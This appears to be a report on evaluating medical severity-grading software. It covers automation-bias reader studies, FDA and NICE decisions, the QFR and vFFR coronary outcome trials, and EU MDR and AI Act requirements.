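The swelling results make a strong case for testing doctor and software together. Radiologists using the software had a higher AUC than either the radiologists or the software alone. The software raised a false alarm in a third of the patients without swelling, and the radiologists dismissed many of those alarms while accepting most of the true findings. For siderosis, the radiologists did better with the software than without it, but not as well as the software alone, so they must have rejected some of its correct findings.

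Radiologists using the software detected more cases of swelling but also raised more false alarms. The extra false alarms would outnumber the extra cases found by more in an ordinary clinic than in the study, where 123 of the 199 patients had swelling. If only 100 of every 1,000 patients had it, then at the study's rates, radiologists using the software would find about 16 more of those patients and raise about 78 more false alarms among the other 900. That may well be worthwhile, since a missed case can mean continuing a drug that is doing harm, whereas a false alarm may mean an extra scan or a needless pause in treatment. But the AUC can't be used to decide whether it is, because it doesn't account for how much each kind of mistake harms the patient.

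The primary endpoints also tested detection more than grading. Liseune, Magalhães and colleagues (2025), who all work for icometrix, looked at the grades themselves in *Assessing the impact of automated assistive automated detection and severity grading software*. For swelling, the three experts' agreement score with one another was 0.878. The radiologists' agreement with the experts rose from 0.78 without the software to 0.83 with it, but the software alone reached 0.853. This suggests that a doctor's review does not always improve the result.

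The radiologists also agreed more with one another when they used the software. Greater agreement is an improvement only if the grades are right, because readers who all copied the same wrong suggestion would also agree more.

### What happens when the software is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. In its summary for FDA, icometrix concluded that automation bias posed little or no risk of worse health outcomes. Yet the radiologists' false alarms for swelling rose from about 8% to 17% of patients without swelling, which suggests they accepted some of the software's mistakes.

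Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan and colleagues studied the effect by planting errors in AI advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI advice, and then with AI advice and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it, with at least a month between sessions. The AI suggested a category on a scale like BI-RADS, and in 30% of cases the researchers secretly moved it by one step. This makes the experiment unusually relevant to severity software, where a grade that is off by one step is a very common error.

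When the radiologists saw the wrong category before making their own judgement, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they saw it afterwards, they abandoned a correct first answer in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Experience helped only somewhat. When the wrong advice came first, the least experienced readers followed it 41.7% of the time and the most experienced 30.0%. With the heatmaps, both overall rates fell to about 17%, but the heatmaps came in the last round, so familiarity with the cases may explain part of the fall.

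The experiment shows that the effect exists, but not how often it would occur in a hospital. It had only six readers from one centre, half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a product on sale should be.

A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the software has not necessarily copied it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and the final diagnosis matched its wrong answer in 93. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without help. The other 12 had changed from right to wrong, compared with 477 diagnoses in the whole trial that had changed from wrong to right. Experiments that plant errors in the software's answers probably exaggerate the harm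 wrong answers do, because planted errors also fall on easy cases, while the software's own errors are often on cases that doctors find hard too.

AI advice can also introduce more errors than it corrects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, with a threshold at 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments they switched to the AI's side of the threshold, and 38 of those switches were from right to wrong. The task is much like deciding whether an artery's value is above or below 0.80.

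The effect of an AI error on readers also depends on its direction. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues, in which ten readers looked at 60 mammograms. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell to 39%, from 71% without the AI. Their specificity rose from 21% to 39% when the AI had marked something harmless. They could inspect a false mark and reject it, but nothing prompted them to look again at an area the AI had left unmarked. If the same holds for severity software, a grade that is too low may be more dangerous than one that is too high. The average result of a reader study can hide this difference unless the researchers report separately on the cases the software got wrong.

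### Knee grades without a reader study

FDA (2026) cleared MediAI-OA, made by the South Korean company CRESCOM, on 15 June 2026. The software grades knee X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, combining grades 0 and 1. It is meant to aid medical professionals, who should not rely on it alone. By the reasoning in FDA's draft, it looks like a candidate for a reader study, but the public summary describes only a standalone test.

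CRESCOM used X-rays of 1,173 people from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study, with separate recruitment sites for training and testing. Trained annotators supplied the reference grades. The endpoints were sensitivity and specificity, which were 87.6% and 86.5% for separating grade 2 or above from the lower grades. CRESCOM stated that the results met its preset criteria but did not publish them.

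The results for individual grades are less impressive. The software agreed with the reference for 90.5% of grade 4 knees and 86.5% of those at grade 0 or 1, but for only 75.0% at grade 3 and 71.7% at grade 2. The summary doesn't show how many of the other grade 2 knees the software graded too low and how many too high.

The figures are also less certain than the published confidence intervals imply. The test covered 11,383 knee readings, including repeat X-rays of the same people at up to seven visits. The intervals extend about one percentage point either side of the main results, which matches what a standard formula gives if every reading comes from a different person. FDA cautions against that assumption in its 2025 draft, and against the similar one in its coronary rule that several arteries from one patient are independent.

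MediAI-OA has no reader study because of its route to market. FDA cleared it as a "medical image management and processing system", the same category as the earlier knee products KOALA (2019) and DeepXray (2023). According to Innolitics' *KOALA*, the special controls for that category are voluntary technical standards for images and video, none of which requires a reader study. The makers of KOALA and DeepXray each ran a standalone test on Osteoarthritis Initiative X-rays, according to the summaries Innolitics reproduces. CRESCOM then claimed that MediAI-OA was equivalent to DeepXray. MediAI-OA gives doctors a finer grade than the two older products, which reported only whether a knee was at grade 2 or above, but it was cleared on the same kind of evidence.

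Reader studies of knee grading are feasible. AuntMinnie's *AI improves evaluations of knee osteoarthritis on x-rays* describes one at three European centres, in which Mathias Brejnebøl and colleagues tested a commercial product. Agreement between readers rose, but only three of the six junior radiologists graded better with the software. A standalone test of the software could not have shown that the other three did not improve.

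### What the checklists ask authors to disclose

Four reporting checklists cover most studies of severity software, and which one applies depends on the kind of study.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends a general checklist from 2015 and applies to most of the tests in this section. Authors should state the reference standard, why they chose it, and whether the people who applied it knew the software's result. They should also describe the data and address possible unfairness between groups of patients. An early item covers the software's intended use and its place in the doctor's workflow, which helps readers see whether a standalone test was enough.

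CLAIM is specific to AI in medical imaging, and its 2024 update goes into the most detail about graders. Authors should state who annotated the images, what qualifications and training they had, and how much they differed from one another and from their own earlier readings. The update also recommends the term "reference standard" instead of "ground truth", which is sensible when the standard is a panel's opinion.

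TRIPOD+AI, also from 2024, covers models that predict a diagnosis or a future outcome. If assessing the outcome requires judgement, authors should report the assessors' qualifications and demographic characteristics. Authors should also report the model's performance in key subgroups.

DECIDE-AI (2022) is for small, early studies in which doctors use the software on real patients. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones, with particular emphasis on the users and how they interact with the software. It is therefore the closest of the four to the idea that researchers should test doctor and software together. FDA's 2025 draft lists it among the resources that makers can consult when planning and reporting clinical studies.

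There are many more such checklists. *AI in Healthcare* summarises a review that found no universal high-quality standard among 26 reporting guidelines for medical AI.

These checklists cover only reporting, so none of them sets a minimum level of performance or requires a company to run a reader study. CRESCOM could fully comply with STARD-AI when publishing its 71.7% for grade 2 knees, even if the figure were 40%.

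## The view that patients must be shown to benefit: guideline bodies and the coronary trials

A reader study ends when the doctor settles on a grade. It doesn't follow whether the patient then gets a drug, gets a stent or is sent home, or whether they have a heart attack in the following months. Guideline committees and the bodies that pay for care want to know what happens to patients in those months, so they treat good agreement with a reference standard as a reason to run a trial in patients, not as a substitute for one.

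Their best argument starts from the pressure wire, which cardiologists rely on because patients did better in randomised trials when doctors used it to choose which arteries to treat. William Fearon makes this point in Fearon and Biscaglia's *Guideline recommendations for QFR should be revisited*, a 2025 debate in the journal EuroIntervention. The trial results could also apply to software that matched the wire in every artery, but they apply to software that matches it in most arteries only if the mismatches do little harm.

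Suppose two programs each agree with the pressure wire on whether an artery is above or below 0.80 in 85 of 100 arteries. The first is wrong only on arteries between 0.78 and 0.82, where a stent and tablets probably serve the patient about equally well. The second is sometimes wrong on an artery at 0.60, and a patient who needed a stent is sent home without one. Although the programs are equally accurate, a trial that counted heart attacks might show a difference in how patients fared. It might also show that the first program's errors were harmless, so requiring evidence of patient benefit does not always count against the software.

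Joost Daemen of Erasmus University Medical Center told TCTMD that the choice between such tools will depend partly on how accurately doctors can use them "at 2 PM in the afternoon or 3 AM in the morning" (*QFR No Match for FFR in Guiding Revascularizations*, 2024).

### How a guideline grades its advice

A guideline committee gives each recommendation a class of recommendation, based on how strongly the committee advises it, and a level of evidence, based on the kind of studies that support it.

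The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) reserves class I for tests and treatments that evidence or general agreement shows to be beneficial, useful and effective. Doctors "should" consider those in class IIa, where the balance of evidence is favourable, and "may" consider those in class IIb, where the case is weaker. Class III covers tests and treatments that are useless or harmful. The ESC also grades the supporting evidence: level A means several randomised trials or a meta-analysis, level B means a single randomised trial or large non-randomised studies, and level C means expert opinion or small studies.

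A committee can combine any class with any level, so it may strongly recommend something on thin evidence because nobody seriously doubts it. The level also doesn't show what the studies compared, so a test can receive level B for outperforming a poor alternative. The pressure wire has class I, level A in both European and American guidelines. In 2024 the ESC gave class I, level B to a software substitute for it, and the dispute over that decision is the best-documented argument about what patients should be able to expect from severity software.

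### What NICE asks

NICE, which weighs a product's benefits against its cost to the health service, has ruled on two programs that analyse the same kind of coronary CT scan.

In February 2017 NICE recommended HeartFlow's FFRct as an option for people with stable, recent chest pain who were having a coronary CT scan. No trial had shown that the software prevented heart attacks, but doctors already had to decide which of these patients needed a catheter examination, and a reassuring result could spare a patient the procedure. NICE estimated a saving of £214 per patient, a figure it revised in 2021. According to NICE, the evidence concerned people whose chance of coronary disease before the scan was between 10% and 90%.

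The expected saving was an estimate from a model. Later in 2021, researchers published FORECAST, a randomised trial of the software in 1,400 British patients with chest pain. Fewer patients had invasive angiography with the software (19%, against 25% with usual care), and rates of serious events were about the same. There was no sign of the expected saving. Care with the software cost £114 more per patient on average, though chance could explain the difference.

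CaRi-Heart, made by the Oxford company Caristo Diagnostics, combines signs of inflammation in the fat around the coronary arteries with other risk factors to estimate a patient's risk of dying from heart disease. NICE's *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in suspected coronary artery disease* (2023) restricted its use to research. The committee accepted that the software probably predicted cardiac death better than a model based on traditional risk factors, although that model did not reflect British practice. But nobody had defined which treatment a high score should lead to, and there were no data on how patients fared afterwards.

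Cost was another worry. The company had set no NHS price, and private patients paid £495 per scan. According to ICT&health's *NHS to deploy AI for earlier detection of heart attack risk* (2026), about 300,000 people a year have a coronary CT scan in England. At the private price, the software could have cost roughly £150 million a year.

The committee thought a trial that followed patients long enough to count deaths would be ideal, but recognised that it would have to be very large and that treatments might change before it finished. It was therefore willing to accept linked evidence, in which separate studies show that the software predicts risk, that doctors change treatment because of it, and that the changed treatment helps those patients. In 2023 the available studies did not yet link these three findings.

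NICE's *Review decision* (2025) describes how the company filled some of the gaps in its evidence. In a British cohort of 3,393 people, the CaRi-Heart software predicted cardiac deaths, though it seemed to overestimate the risk for people with obstructed arteries. In another exercise, doctors at four NHS trusts chose treatments for 744 patients and then saw the software's reports. They changed their recommendations for 45% of the patients, mostly by starting a statin or raising the dose.

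Researchers built a model from these results and a meta-analysis of statin trials. It predicted 12% fewer cardiac deaths and 11% fewer heart attacks, at a cost of £1,371 to £3,244 for each extra year of life in full health, depending on the price of the software. NICE has traditionally regarded anything below £20,000 as good value. The evidence was weakest on the effect of statins. NICE was unsure whether they would work as well in people whom CaRi-Heart had sorted into risk groups as in people whom the statin researchers had sorted by other means. It also noted that doctors had begun prescribing statins more widely since the 744 patients were assessed, leaving less room for the software to change treatment.

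NICE then assessed the product for routine use. NICE's *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in adults with suspected coronary artery disease* (2026) reserves this category for products that meet a national need and may suit widespread use. On 2 December 2026 NICE recommended CaRi-Heart for everyone who has a cardiac CT scan after chest pain, according to *Groundbreaking AI technology that predicts heart attack risk approved for NHS use*, from the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre, which backed the research behind the product. A year earlier NICE had found no direct evidence on patients' outcomes, so the recommendation probably rests on linked evidence. If so, even a body that insists on benefit to patients will recommend a product without an outcome trial when it finds the chain of separate studies convincing.

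### QFR wins a class I recommendation

The quantitative flow ratio (QFR) estimates FFR from an angiogram, the X-ray film that a cardiologist takes after injecting dye into the coronary arteries. The patient still needs a catheter, but the cardiologist doesn't need the pressure wire or the drug that widens the small vessels. Software reconstructs the artery in three dimensions from the film and calculates the pressure drop, and the operator corrects the artery's outline where necessary.

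Cardiologists needed something easier than the pressure wire, which many of them rarely use despite its class I recommendation. At a conference covered by TCTMD, Birgitte Krogsgaard Andersen of Aarhus University Hospital said that doctors trust their own reading of the angiogram and doubt the wire's long-term value, and that payment systems do not reward its use.

The first large outcome trial, FAVOR III China, appeared in the Lancet in 2021. It included 3,825 patients with at least one narrowing that appeared to block 50% to 90% of the artery. Doctors used QFR to choose which arteries to treat in half the patients and judged the angiogram by eye in the other half. A sham procedure kept patients from knowing their group. The trial was designed to show superiority, so it had no non-inferiority margin. Within a year, 5.8% of the QFR group and 8.8% of the other group had died, suffered a heart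 attack or needed a further procedure because of poor blood flow, a difference of 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 4.7). At two years, both men and women still had better outcomes with QFR.

On this basis, the ESC's 2024 guideline on chronic coronary syndromes (stable coronary disease) gave QFR a class I, level B recommendation for assessing intermediate narrowings. One randomised trial is enough for level B. But the trial had compared QFR with doctors' visual assessment rather than with the pressure wire, and the guideline put QFR in the same class as the wire.

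Before a randomised trial had compared QFR with the wire, the case for it relied on studies of agreement. Holm, Andersen and Götberg (2024), in *Quantitative flow ratio will supplant wire-based physiological indices*, noted that QFR agreed well with FFR and was quick to use. According to the commentary *Angiography-based QFR analysis falls short compared with FFR*, most of the earlier successes of QFR and similar systems had been of this kind, and hospitals were adopting the systems without waiting for a trial.

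### FAVOR III Europe

That comparison came out in October 2024. Medis Medical Imaging, which makes the QFR software, paid for it. The senior author, Niels Ramsing Holm, and the first author, Andersen, were two of the three cardiologists who had just described QFR's good agreement with the wire.

FAVOR III Europe was a non-inferiority trial. The researchers decided in advance to tolerate up to 3.4 extra events per 100 patients, and QFR would count as non-inferior only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lay below that margin. They enrolled 2,000 patients, more than three-quarters of them men, at 34 centres in 11 countries. Each patient had at least one narrowing that appeared to block 40% to 90% of the artery and had not caused a recent heart attack. Doctors used QFR for 1,008 patients and the wire for 992.

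Within a year, 67 patients in the QFR group (6.7%) and 41 in the wire group (4.2%) died, had a heart attack or needed an unplanned procedure to restore blood flow. The American College of Cardiology's *FAVOR III Europe Trial* gives the difference as 2.5 percentage points (90% confidence interval 0.9 to 4.2). QFR failed because the upper end of that interval exceeded the margin. The whole interval was also above zero, which means patients guided by QFR did significantly worse.

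How reassuring a finding of non-inferiority is depends on the margin. The observed difference of 2.5 points was smaller than the 3.4 that the researchers had been prepared to tolerate. With four times as many patients and the same difference, the interval would have run from about 1.7 to 3.3, and QFR would have been both "non-inferior" and clearly worse.

The software also led to more treatment. Doctors implanted 823 stents in the QFR group and 650 in the wire group. The median QFR value was 0.81, against 0.84 for the wire. The two methods differed most in the circumflex artery, at the back of the heart, where QFR rated 37.1% of narrowings as significant and the wire rated 15.4%.

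More stents could mean more complications, but the patients whose treatment was deferred because of QFR also did badly. *The pressure wire holds its ground*, by Collet, Ikeda and Mizukami, reports an analysis of the 1,122 patients whose doctors deferred treatment because the result was above 0.80. In the following year, 5.6% of those assessed with QFR had a serious event, compared with 2.8% of those assessed with the wire. The software may therefore have overestimated severity in some patients and underestimated it in others. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the two methods selected different patients for deferral.

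Andersen, Holm and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative flow ratio versus fractional flow reserve*, followed the patients for a second year. By then 9.7% of the QFR group and 7.4% of the wire group had had an event (hazard ratio 1.34, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.81). The interval now includes 1, the value for no difference, but the gap between the groups was 2.3 percentage points, close to the 2.5 at one year. In the second year, 3.2% of each group had an event, so the extra harm in the QFR group came in the first year.

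### Should the recommendation go?

In a passage quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *FAVOR III Europe* (2024), the investigators wrote that their results "do not support the use of QFR if FFR is available" and could have implications for guidelines. Collet and colleagues called on the ESC to reconsider.

In the EuroIntervention debate, Fearon argued for revising QFR's Class I recommendation. Class I requires evidence or general agreement that a test is beneficial, and Fearon saw neither after FAVOR III Europe. The guideline could still recommend QFR for hospitals without a pressure wire, since it outperforms visual assessment, but Fearon doubted that many hospitals would have QFR and no pressure wire. Fearon also objected to the guideline's use of a brand name, since it recommends "drug-eluting stents" without naming a manufacturer and could likewise have recommended "angiography-derived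 physiology".

Simone Biscaglia, on the other side, agreed that QFR had so far done better than visual assessment and worse than the pressure wire, but thought it too early to call it inferior. FAVOR III Europe had assumed an event rate of 6.7% in each group. The QFR group matched that rate, while the pressure-wire group's 4.2% was out of line with other trials. Biscaglia also found it odd that QFR had classified more arteries as diseased, yet had worse results in those it cleared. Similar trials of other software were under way, and independent data suggested that the products perform about equally well, so FAVOR III Europe would look like an outlier if those trials succeeded.

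The point about the wire group is weaker than it seems. At the expected rate, the group would have had about 66 events, and chance alone would very rarely reduce that to 41. More probably, the patients were healthier than the planners had assumed. Collet and colleagues note that a third had no symptoms. But the QFR group did not have fewer events than expected, as it should have if the patients were healthier.

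Fearon's question about hospitals without a wire has a better answer than the one given in the debate. Many hospitals have the wire but leave it unused, so the practical alternative to QFR is often the doctor's visual estimate. The editorial *Expanding physiology beyond the wire* describes the evaluation of such software as a test of whether these measurements can reach more patients without worse outcomes. On that view, QFR deserves some recommendation, though not one as strong as the wire's.

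The two sides also disagreed less than the format implied. Biscaglia wrote that routine use should wait for fully automatic analysis, because operators can alter the results of every current system. That condition is hard to reconcile with a class I recommendation for the current version. Fearon and Biscaglia both had financial ties to the field. Fearon had ties to Abbott, which sells pressure wires, and to HeartFlow and CathWorks, which make rival software. Biscaglia had ties to Abbott and to Pulse Medical, which makes QFR software.

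### Two more trials

*Angiography-derived fractional flow reserve- vs usual care-guided percutaneous coronary intervention* (Serruys, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reports an interim analysis of PIONEER IV, published because FAVOR III Europe had raised concerns about safety. It covers the first 1,270 patients, about 60% of the planned 2,130, with any type of coronary disease. Doctors used QFR for 631 of them and treated the other 639 as they normally would. Death, stroke, heart attack or a further procedure occurred in 6.9% of the QFR group and 6.8% of the usual-care group. The difference was well within the non-inferiority margin, so Serruys and colleagues declared QFR non-inferior, subject to confirmation in the full trial.

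FAST III tested a different product, vessel fractional flow reserve (vFFR), which also works from a three-dimensional reconstruction of the angiogram. The trial compared vFFR directly with the wire at 37 European sites, in patients with narrowings of 30% to 80%. *Angiography-Based Physiology to Guide Coronary Revascularization* (2026) reports almost identical results in the two groups, with 80 events among 1,116 patients with vFFR and 79 among 1,095 with the wire. Pie Medical Imaging and Siemens Healthineers funded the trial.

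| Trial | Software | Compared with | Patients | Events in one year (software, comparator) | Difference in percentage points | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVOR III China | QFR | Angiogram read by eye | 3,825 | 5.8%, 8.8% | −3.0 (95% CI −4.7 to −1.4) | None |
| FAVOR III Europe | QFR | Pressure wire | 2,000 | 6.7%, 4.2% | 2.5 (90% CI 0.9 to 4.2) | 3.4 |
| PIONEER IV (interim) | QFR | Usual care | 1,270 | 6.9%, 6.8% | 0.11 (95% CI −2.70 to 2.92) | 3.2 |
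| FAST III | vFFR | Pressure wire | 2,211 | 7.5%, 7.5% | −0.02 (95% CI −2.25 to 2.21) | 3.0 |

FAST III complicates Fearon's proposal for generic wording. If the 2024 guideline had recommended "angiography-derived physiology", it would have endorsed vFFR based on a trial of another product. If the ESC had then withdrawn the recommendation in 2025, vFFR would have lost its endorsement a year before it succeeded in its own trial. A brand name is awkward in a guideline, but it limits the recommendation to the product that was tested.

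The class I recommendation for QFR remained in place after the first round of criticism. In early 2026, Serruys and colleagues still described the European result as "potentially impacting" that recommendation.

### Why the results differ

The choice of comparator explains much of the pattern. QFR did better than visual assessment and worse than the pressure wire. In PIONEER IV, doctors in the usual-care group used the wire or similar software for 41% of the narrowings and judged the rest by eye, and the results with QFR were level with theirs. All three QFR trials are consistent with QFR ranking somewhere between visual assessment and the wire, as the FAVOR III Europe investigators had concluded.

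Serruys and colleagues offer two other reasons why QFR did better in their trial, and neither seems strong. Doctors in PIONEER IV repeated the measurement after inserting a stent and could then improve the result, but this led to extra treatment in only 11 cases. They also followed the QFR result for 97.6% of the narrowings, which Serruys and colleagues credit to careful selection and supervision of the hospitals, but doctors in FAVOR III Europe followed the test result about as often, for roughly 97% of narrowings.

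FAST III is harder to reconcile with FAVOR III Europe, because both used the wire as the comparator in broadly similar European patients. The software may differ in important ways. An independent evaluation cited by Collet and colleagues put the accuracy of such programs at about 75%, and Biscaglia's sources found them similar. But programs with similar accuracy can still make different errors, and QFR's results in the circumflex artery look like a specific fault.

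Differences between operators may also explain the result. Inexperience is an unlikely cause, since doctors in FAVOR III Europe had to have done at least 30 QFR cases and submitted 15 for expert feedback. Holm suspected both the software and variation between operators, which grows as narrowings become more complex.

Doctors also knew which test each patient had had. A cardiologist who distrusts the software may be quicker to bring back a patient it has cleared, which would inflate the number of unplanned procedures. Heart attacks are less open to this influence, and they accounted for most of the gap. They occurred in 3.7% of the QFR group and 2.0% of the wire group.

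Chance could plausibly explain why the two trials' estimates differ by about 2.5 percentage points. A rough calculation from their confidence intervals suggests that a difference at least this large would arise about one time in ten even if QFR and vFFR were equally good, which is too often to conclude that vFFR is the better product. The FAST III results are also compatible with up to 2.2 extra events per 100 patients with vFFR, not far below the difference that damaged QFR's reputation.

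### Whether every product needs such a trial

Developers object that trials like these take years and cost more than most products will ever earn, and that the maker will have changed the software before the results are out. The arithmetic supports them. For a non-inferiority trial with a 90% chance of success when the two strategies are equally good, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

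n = 8.6 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected share of patients who have an event, d is the margin, and 8.6 reflects the chosen error rates. Using the 6.7% and 3.4 points from FAVOR III Europe gives an n of about 930, close to the 1,000 per group that the researchers enrolled. Halving the margin to 1.7 points, which many patients might think reasonable, raises n to about 3,700. No maker of knee-grading software could pay for a trial that large, and it would be a waste for a grade that mainly guides physiotherapy.

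But the objection is weaker for coronary software. Four trials have reported on more than 9,000 patients, and manufacturers paid for at least two of those trials. A wrong result can leave someone with a needless stent or an untreated artery, and a test used on so many patients can earn back the cost of a trial. It makes sense to demand outcome trials where the software's result leads almost directly to an invasive procedure or to a decision against one. Elsewhere, NICE's linked evidence is a fair alternative, provided that someone has tested each link in the kind of patient the software will be used on.

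A software update need not require a new trial. The maker could run each new version on the stored angiograms from its trial and show how many patients' estimates would have moved across the 0.80 threshold. If almost none would have, the original result still applies.

The same method could narrow the present dispute at little expense. Researchers could run both QFR and vFFR on the angiograms from FAVOR III Europe and FAST III to see whether vFFR also flags so many circumflex arteries, and whether it would have identified the patients whom QFR wrongly cleared. In early 2025 Collet and colleagues described a smaller project of this kind, in which an expert laboratory was re-reading the arteries that later caused trouble. If the experts' QFR values are right where the hospitals' were wrong, the remedy is automation or better training. The software is at fault if the experts get the same wrong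 values.

Answering some questions will take data from more patients. The complete PIONEER IV results would show whether QFR does as well as usual care. ALL-RISE, which compares a third product, FFRangio, with the wire, can help show whether QFR is the exception. Pooling the individual patient records from all the comparisons with the wire, using the same definitions of heart attack and unplanned procedure, would give a firmer answer than any single trial.

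## What Europe, the United Kingdom and other jurisdictions require

The European Union does not require a company to run an outcome trial before selling coronary software, or to use the pressure wire as the reference standard. It has no equivalent of the US special controls, which set out the tests for one type of device. Its Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745, or MDR) places the same general duties on every device, and each manufacturer must work out how they apply to its own product.

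The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires devices that diagnose or measure, including severity software, to be accurate, precise and stable enough for their intended purpose. The maker must state the limits of the device's accuracy, and software must also give repeatable and reliable results. The MDR doesn't set a minimum accuracy. The maker proposes one in a clinical evaluation, using its own studies and the published literature to argue that the device's benefits outweigh its risks.

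For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body then audits the maker's quality system, examines its technical file and issues the certificate that allows the maker to put a CE mark on the product. Notified bodies are certifiers, mostly private companies, that national authorities designate and supervise. There were 51 by October 2025, according to MedTech Dive. For medium-risk devices, a notified body may examine one representative product from a group of similar ones, so a company can get certificates for several related programs before anyone outside it has read every file.

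The best argument for this approach is that it covers a new kind of product from the start. FDA writes special controls when the first device of a type arrives, and until then a new product may end up under controls written for something else. For example, FDA cleared CRESCOM's knee software as an image management system based on a standalone test. In the EU, CRESCOM would have to justify the knee grade itself in a clinical evaluation. It could rely on a rival's data only if the two products were equivalent, including having similar software algorithms, and it had sufficient access to those data, which a rival has little reason to grant. The EU duties also apply to ordinal grades, which FDA's guidance on measurements leaves out.

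### Classification under Rule 11

The MDR's four risk classes are I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11 in Annex VIII puts software in class IIa if doctors use its output to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It moves up to class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. For example, the EU's official guidance on classification assigns class III to software that analyses images to guide treatment in acute stroke.

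Software that estimates FFR is harder to classify. An estimate that is too low may lead to a needless stent, which suggests class IIb, while one that is too high may send a patient home with an artery that later causes a fatal heart attack, which suggests class III. Class IIb seems more natural because the patients are stable and a cardiologist reviews the result, but a strict notified body could reasonably disagree. Software that grades knee disease would start in class IIa, but it would be hard to keep there if its maker promoted it for choosing candidates for joint replacement.

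Under the directives that the MDR replaced, makers placed much of their software in class I and certified it themselves. MedTech Dive reports that the EU has extended the transition for older devices to 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class. Until then, a European hospital may be using severity software that no notified body has assessed under the MDR, if the maker has met the conditions for the extension and hasn't changed the product significantly.

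### The clinical evaluation of an estimated FFR

In March 2020 the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the EU's national authorities, published guidance on the clinical evaluation of software (MDCG 2020-1). It isn't binding, but notified bodies use it. A maker should provide three kinds of evidence.

Valid clinical association is the link between the software's output and the patient's condition. For FFR, the maker can cite the pressure-wire trials and the guidelines based on them instead of running a new study. The maker of a newly invented score, such as one for inflammation around the arteries, would have to establish the link first.

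Technical performance is the software's ability to produce its intended output accurately, reliably and precisely from the images it receives. Evidence of this would include the comparison with pressure-wire measurements, repeat runs on the same scan, tests on poor images and HeartFlow's American error table.

Clinical performance is the software's ability to give clinically relevant results in the patients and setting it is meant for. Suitable measures include sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, and the maker should also consider whether doctors can use the product correctly. HeartFlow's per-patient results are evidence of clinical performance. The guidance allows a maker to use stored scans where these answer the question, so a prospective study isn't always necessary.

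The three parts come from a 2017 document of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. FDA withdrew the same document as guidance in January 2026, so makers still have official advice on this subject in Europe but no longer in the United States.

However, the advice sets no maximum error and does not say how to report agreement, so the notified body would have to decide whether a correlation coefficient alone is enough. A maker also does not have to show that patients live longer or have fewer heart attacks. The MDR counts outcomes related to diagnosis as a clinical benefit, so an accurate estimate can qualify on its own. A maker of angiogram software could satisfy all three parts with agreement studies like those that made QFR look promising before FAVOR III Europe.

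### What outsiders can see

Critics of the European system object that outsiders cannot tell what evidence a notified body demanded. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. For class IIb software, the EU's device database, Eudamed, can list the product and its certificate, but it need not show what the maker compared the software with or how closely the results agreed. Two notified bodies could accept quite different evidence for competing products, and hospitals might never know.

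Published research fills only part of the gap. In 2021, Kicky van Leeuwen and colleagues found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of 100 CE-marked AI products for radiology. A hospital therefore could not assume that a CE-marked product had such evidence. Most of those products had reached the market under the older, laxer directives, so the figure is a poor guide to what notified bodies now require.

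Defenders of the system can reply that confidentiality allows closer scrutiny, because makers will disclose trade secrets and failures that they would not publish. They can add that American summaries also omit information, such as the acceptance criteria in CRESCOM's. The MDR also requires makers to state a measuring device's accuracy in its instructions.

This is a fair defence of the checking, but it doesn't help a hospital choosing between two products. An accuracy figure means little to a buyer who doesn't know which patients, scanners and reference standard were used to produce it. Makers have already documented these details for the notified body, so a short public summary for classes IIa and IIb would add little work.

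### What the AI Act adds

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act applies alongside the MDR. Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment. Severity software in class IIa or above will therefore usually count as high-risk. The Act's definition of AI depends on whether a system infers how to produce its output. A program that used a trained model to trace the arteries would meet this definition, but one that only solved fixed flow equations might not.

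Articles 10, 13, 14 and 15 of the AI Act set out the duties for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the latest changes to the text. The maker must use training and test sets that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom hospitals will use the system. It must also check those sets for gaps and for what the Act calls biases, which here means subgroup differences that could harm people's health or amount to discrimination.

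The Act's accuracy duty resembles the MDR's. The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act sets no figure. The maker must declare the level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions. The Act goes further than the MDR on transparency, since the instructions must also describe the circumstances in which the system may fail and, where appropriate, how it performs for specific groups of people.

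Human oversight means the maker must design the system so that a doctor can understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. The Act explicitly requires that the doctor be able to stay aware of automation bias. A warning in the manual may not be enough, since the radiologists in Filippo Pesapane's experiment often followed the planted errors. A maker that took the duty seriously would test whether its display helps doctors catch mistakes.

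EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, which makes it difficult for makers to check for differences between ethnic groups. A new Article 4a allows makers to use such data in exceptional cases. The maker must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It may not pass the data to anyone else, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

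### Which AI Act rules apply to medical devices, and when

The high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028.

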